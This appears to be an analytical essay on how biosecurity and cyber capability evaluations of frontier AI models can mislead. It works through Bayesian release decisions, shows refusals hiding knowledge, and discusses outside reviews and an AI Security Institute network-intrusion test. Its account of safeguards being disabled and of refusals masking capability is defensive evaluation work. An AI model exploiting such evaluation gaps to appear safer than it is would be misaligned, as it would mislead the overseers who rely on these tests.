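OpenAI continued to classify GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, according to *BioTIER*. The company ran some tests on its later GPT-6.2 Astra that it does not yet know how to interpret. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of one in which the model carried out a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. OpenAI had not decided what result in this test would be concerning. It also asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards, and they found it weak at this. Their finding is mildly reassuring, but if one in four such experts could have gotten something dangerous from the model, two experts would both have failed 56% of the time.

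Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the level it considers critical, which leaves room for errors in the test. If refusals or a faulty answer key lower a dangerous model's score by several points, the score may still be high enough to set off the alert. *BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not the critical level, and that the company took precautions. Tech Policy Press' *How to say no to the next AI release* describes an earlier Google announcement, in 2025, that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks.

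The essay on warning levels argues that developers need more such early thresholds. No company can ethically test whether its model could help someone build a complete biological weapon. A company needs evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold defined by that outcome, but it can conclude that the model hasn't by pointing to one missing step. This biases conclusions toward "not crossed", even if everyone acts in good faith. The essay suggests triggers that companies can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how much human correction the model needs. It doesn't say where to set them, and such measurements would have their own artifacts, but smaller steps would make each decision depend less on a single judgment.

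European law leaves much of this judgment to developers. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks. The accompanying Code of Practice covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offense, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. But Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* that the law doesn't specify which technical evaluations provide meaningful evidence about these risks. The EU's AI Office has started to commission evaluations itself, and SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop the biological ones.

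Companies can demonstrate compliance with the Act by signing the Code, which requires them to give the AI Office their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests. Still, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a definition, a developer could estimate the chance that its model is dangerous but not know whether that chance was too high.

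### A worked decision

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it. The test gives a high score to 90% of dangerous models and a low score to 90% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous, and 20 of these get low scores. The other 800 are harmless, and 720 of these get low scores. A model with a low score therefore has a 20 in 740 chance, or 2.7%, of being dangerous.

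In general, let p be the chance of danger before the test, m the miss rate (the share of dangerous models that get low scores) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless models that get high scores). Then

P(dangerous, given a low score) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

P(dangerous, given a high score) = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f)

Artifacts that lower scores mainly raise the miss rate, while shortcuts mainly raise the false-alarm rate. The table changes one rate at a time:

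| Test | Chance of danger after a low score | Chance of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time either way | 2.7% | 69% |
| Miss rate of 40% | 10% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate of 50% | 4.8% | 31% |

Whether these differences matter depends on how the cost of safeguards, C, compares with the loss from releasing a dangerous model without them, L. Safeguards are worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is greater than C/L.

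If the loss is 20 times the cost of safeguards, the cut-off is a 5% chance of danger. A low score on the accurate test leaves a 2.7% chance, so the developer can release the model without extra safeguards. If artifacts have raised the miss rate to 40%, the same score leaves a 10% chance, and the model needs extra safeguards. Shortcuts don't change the decision, because a model with a high score needs safeguards whether the chance of danger is 69% or 31%.

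If the loss is only twice the cost of safeguards, the cut-off is 50%, and the choice of test matters only when the score is high. After a low score, the model doesn't need safeguards, whether the chance of danger is 2.7% or 10%. After a high score, it needs them if the score came from the accurate test, but not if it came from the test with shortcuts.

For weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, a ratio of 20 seems more realistic than 2, and the true ratio may be far higher, though nobody can measure it well. Anthropic reports that its ASL-3 safeguards placed only a reasonable burden on its operations. This is some evidence that C is modest, but it doesn't include the burden on users whose legitimate questions the safeguards block.

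A developer that doesn't know its test has a high miss rate can do worse than one that runs no test. The table below gives the total cost for 1,000 models at the 20-to-1 ratio, where one set of safeguards costs 1. In the last three rows, the developer applies safeguards only after a high score.

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on every model, no test | 1,000 |
| Test that is right 90% of the time either way | 660 |
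| Test with a false-alarm rate of 50% | 980 |
| Test with a miss rate of 40% | 1,800 |

The test with a 40% miss rate leads to the largest total loss because it clears 80 dangerous models, each with a loss of 20. A developer that knew the miss rate would ignore the scores and put safeguards on every model. If the other numbers stay the same, low scores are useful for clearing models only if the miss rate is below about 19%.

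The estimated chance of danger before testing matters as much as the test. If it is above about 32%, even a low score on the accurate test leaves more than a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. This may be partly why developers have stopped trying to rule out the lesser dangers for their strongest models. When a model is better than its predecessors at nearly everything, a single low score on a biology test is not enough to show that it is safe.

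A second test helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. If two tests each have a 40% miss rate and their errors are independent, low scores on both reduce the chance that the model is dangerous to 4.7%. If the model scored low on both because it refused the same kinds of questions, the second score adds almost nothing, and the chance is still about 10%. A multiple-choice test and a task that uses tools are therefore a better pair than two multiple-choice tests.

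These calculations also assume that safeguards work completely. If safeguards prevent only half the expected loss, the cut-off rises from 5% to 10%. Half the danger then remains even with the safeguards on, so the higher cut-off does not make release safer, and it may be better not to release a model that is probably dangerous. Safeguards can also fail through mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of harmful biological content and the records of what the filters had flagged. Anthropic later had the conversations reviewed by a model, which marked 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams.

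### Estimating the most that a model could know

Real scores are percentages, not simply high or low. To rule out a dangerous level of knowledge, an evaluator should assume the model has the highest level consistent with its score.

Suppose a model scores 45% on a baking test with 400 four-option questions. The usual correction for blind guessing gives an estimate of 27% of answers known. But the evaluator has reason to think that the guess rate is between 0.25 and 0.46 and that the model loses up to a tenth of the answers it knows. The highest estimate combines the lowest guess rate with the highest loss rate:

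(0.45 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.25) = 31%

The score also has a margin of error of about 4.9 points because the test is only a sample of possible questions. Using the top of that margin, 49.9%, raises the estimate to 38%. If the developer had decided beforehand to require safeguards for any model that knows at least 35% of the answers, this model would need them under the more careful estimate but not under the usual correction.

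To claim that the model has the knowledge, the evaluator should use the lowest estimate consistent with the score. In this example that is zero, because a model without the knowledge could score 46% through shortcuts. The score is therefore compatible with knowledge of anywhere from none of the answers to more than a third of them. It can't settle whether the model has the hazardous knowledge, which is the ambiguity Anthropic describes.

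Using the worst plausible value for everything at once is deliberately cautious and will flag some harmless models. That makes sense when the cut-off is 5%, but not when it is 50%. Evaluators can narrow the range by measuring the model's own guess and loss rates, for example with a choices-only test and a manual check of the replies marked wrong.

Emmerson and colleagues were similarly cautious in measuring whether models respond safely to harmful requests. They rephrased each request in four ways and also put it into a simulated work situation. When they counted each model's worst response to a request instead of its average, the safety scores of 18 models fell by 14 to 37 points.

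Some of that fall is inevitable when one picks the worst of several results. If a model responds badly to 10% of requests at random, its average score is 90%, but its worst-of-five score is 59%. The lower figure is more relevant when a malicious user can keep rewording a request. It allows a fair comparison between two models only if both had the same number of attempts.

### What to publish with the score

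Outsiders can judge how an artifact affected a score only if the developer publishes more than the score. These results would cover the main problems and need little extra testing:

| Result to publish | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Scores on the full test and on the cleaned subset | Shortcuts, and cleaning that removed real knowledge |
| Choices-only score | A guess rate above chance |
| Refusal rate, with scores that include and exclude refusals | Knowledge hidden by refusals |
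| Share of replies with no readable answer | Formatting and extraction faults |
| Scores on public and private questions | Prior exposure to the test |
| Number of questions and attempts | Chance differences |

No single score is enough for a deployment decision. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, publishing only the cleaned score would have made the unfiltered model look less knowledgeable than it probably was.

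SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a good example of how to report refusals. OpenAI turned off its biological content filter for the test, and SecureBio published refusal rates with the scores and marked models that refused a large share of the questions. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on the human pathogens test and refused almost no questions. Claude Opus 4 did better on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test. If refusals counted as errors, it would score below 10%, and an evaluator who saw only that number might mistake one of the more capable models for one of the weakest. Its score on the answered questions is also uncertain, because it comes from less than a tenth of the attempts.

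This effect is much larger than the one Meta found for open models. Refusals can also hide progress over time. In SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, some newer models score below older ones from the same developer because they refuse more biology tasks.

A model can still help a user after refusing a request. GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23% of attempts at one sensitive ABC-Bench task, but usually still submitted a partially correct answer. On a protein design test, it sometimes declined a request and then suggested an alternative that met many of the original criteria. Scoring these attempts as zero, or leaving them out, would understate what a user could obtain, so evaluators should also grade whatever the model produced after refusing.

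SecureBio's margins of error are less helpful. It reports GPT-5.5's score on the Virology Capabilities Test as 52.0% ± 0.3%, but a margin that small can reflect only variation between repeated attempts at the same 322 questions. Including sampling error from the choice of questions makes the 95% margin about 5.5 points. A developer that relied on the smaller margin could treat a one-point difference as meaningful.

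SecureBio has also published its general practices, which address several other artifacts. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training. It keeps some questions private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the rest. It also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests to help it find out whether the tests have leaked, and doesn't give developers the answers to its private tests. If it finds a mistake in a report, it publishes a correction.

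### Checking low scores as carefully as high ones

Developers have more reason to question a high score than a low one, because a high score may delay a release or add safeguards. Checking only the high scores for flaws makes a test less reliable for ruling out danger, even if each check is honest.

A developer could repeat the test after every high score and clear the model if the second score is low. If the test is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, this lowers the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% but raises the miss rate from 10% to 19%. Repeating the test after every low score instead, and clearing a model only if both scores are low, lowers the miss rate to 1% but raises the false-alarm rate to 19%. With misses weighted 20 times as heavily as false alarms, the weighted error total for 1,000 models is 930 for repeating high scores and 390 for repeating low ones, compared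 with 660 for testing each model once. When misses are weighted this heavily, it is therefore more important to recheck low scores. The second test should use a different format or scoring method, since an exact repeat would have the same artifacts.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross the novel-weapons threshold. An outside review from September 2026, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees based on the public evidence, but finds that evidence thinner than it should be. The conclusion depended heavily on the judgment of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons.

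One of the automated tests, which involved modeling and designing RNA sequences, may also have understated what Mythos 5.1 could do. The model could use up to a million tokens, and the reviewers estimate that its human competitors had two to ten times as many resources. They ask Anthropic to give the model more computation or to publish how its score changes as the allowance grows. The second request is a good check for any low score, because a score that is still rising when the allowance runs out is a lower limit on the model's ability and can't rule out greater ability.

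The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had not asked any outside group to assess the model's chemical and biological capabilities. They cite SecureBio's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report as a model for an outside assessment, with access to all the unpublished data behind the company's conclusion and answers to follow-up questions. Anthropic's framework allows for external review, but the company doesn't always seek it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request a review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

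Outside reviews are more useful if readers can see what changed because of them. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) that covers automated AI research. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report, and explained the differences. It recommended reading the original, which assessed the report as Anthropic had first submitted it. The same practice would be valuable for biology tests, where a company might correct an answer key or add a missing refusal rate after an outsider asks about it.

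### The costs of caution

Restricting a model whenever its test results are unclear may block a lot of useful research. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic's newer models restrict "a wide range of dual-use biological research queries". The company acknowledges that the same information could help someone develop a vaccine. In five cases of possible weapons-related work, it banned the accounts of working scientists, though it said it could not assert that they intended harm. In a separate check on activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects in 30 days, most of them ordinary civilian science.

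*Anthropic please don't ruin bio* (2026) argues more broadly against precaution. It argues that all technology can be misused, and that Anthropic should have to show that AI in biology has an unusually bad balance of harm and benefit. Like other critics, it also argues that the real bottleneck is slow laboratory work, which limits how much danger AI can add. It lists errors in BioMysteryBench, one of Anthropic's biology benchmarks, including wrong species and ambiguous conventions, and cites them as a reason to distrust the company's warnings.

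The bottleneck argument is a reason to start with a lower estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous. If that estimate is 5% instead of 20%, a low score reduces it to 2.3%, even if the test misses 40% of dangerous models. That is below the 5% cut-off, so the developer can release the model without extra safeguards. The disagreement is then mostly about how hard the laboratory work is. The human trials are better evidence on that than any knowledge score, though only for novices using 2025 models.

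The benchmark errors are weaker support for the essay's conclusion. They are a fair reason to check Anthropic's work, but errors in an answer key usually lower a strong model's score. If BioMysteryBench has many such errors, Anthropic's models may be better at biology than their scores suggest.

Even if the critics are right that safeguards block research, that cost belongs in the calculation and doesn't override it. If blocked research makes safeguards ten times as costly, the ratio of loss to cost falls from 20 to 2 and the cut-off rises from 5% to 50%. That is when false alarms change the decision, so critics of precaution have a strong interest in removing shortcuts from tests. Developers do too, because in the earlier table, raising the false-alarm rate from 10% to 50% added 320 unnecessary sets of safeguards per 1,000 models. An inflated score is a good reason to build a better test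 and to keep the safeguards until its results are in. It is not evidence that the model is safe, because a dangerous model would also score well.

Narrower safeguards would block fewer legitimate requests. *BioTIER* divides its 542 requests into three groups: models should refuse 249 of the most dangerous for general users, answer another 149 only for verified researchers, and answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, for everyone. The paper cites earlier work on 32 models in which those that blocked more harmful requests also tended to reject more harmless ones. But it also cites evidence that further training can reduce wrongful refusals without making a model less safe.

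If better targeting halved the cost of safeguards, the ratio would rise to 40 and the cut-off would fall to 2.5%. Safeguards would then be justified even after a low score on the accurate test, because the chance of danger would still be 2.7%. When safeguards cost less, the decision depends less on a flawed test, because a developer can apply them without first proving that a model is dangerous.

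Caution is more disruptive when it is unplanned. SecureBio says that after the release of Claude Fable, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the government later lifted its restrictions. The dispute concerned the model's safeguards rather than a biology score, but a developer that waits for an undeniable result before preparing could face a similarly drastic choice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes its shared biosafety threshold as a point at which a model may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. Further assessment is a less disruptive first response to a doubtful score, as long as the model isn't available without safeguards in the meantime.

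### A flawed success on a cyber test

In its December 2026 report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the UK AI Security Institute describes how two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. A known setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

The error made the task easier, so the result probably overstates what the models could do from the intended starting point. But the network was well protected and had no deliberately planted weakness, and both models did original security research to get through. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, so if it had the same extra access, that access alone was not enough to get through.

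The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. That is reasonable if missing a danger is much worse than applying safeguards. Under the earlier assumptions, even if the setup error let half of all harmless models pass, a model that passed would still have a 31% chance of being dangerous, far above the 5% cut-off.

The same error would make a failure more reassuring. Suppose the extra access lowered the miss rate to 2% while raising the false-alarm rate to 50%. A model that still failed would have only a 1% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2.7% for a model that failed the accurate test. An error that took access away would make a success more convincing but leave a failure as weak evidence of safety. An evaluator who finds a fault after a test should therefore work out whether it made success more or less likely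 before deciding whether to discard the result.

The institute turned off the models' safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring capability because an attacker may find a way around them. The network also had no active defenders, so even with the setup error corrected, the result can't show whether the models would succeed against a company that was watching for intruders.

The error should be cheap to correct. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 20 more runs from the intended starting point would cost about $3,400 in model use. OpenAI could keep its precautionary rating in the meantime and use the new success rate to decide whether the extra access had mattered.
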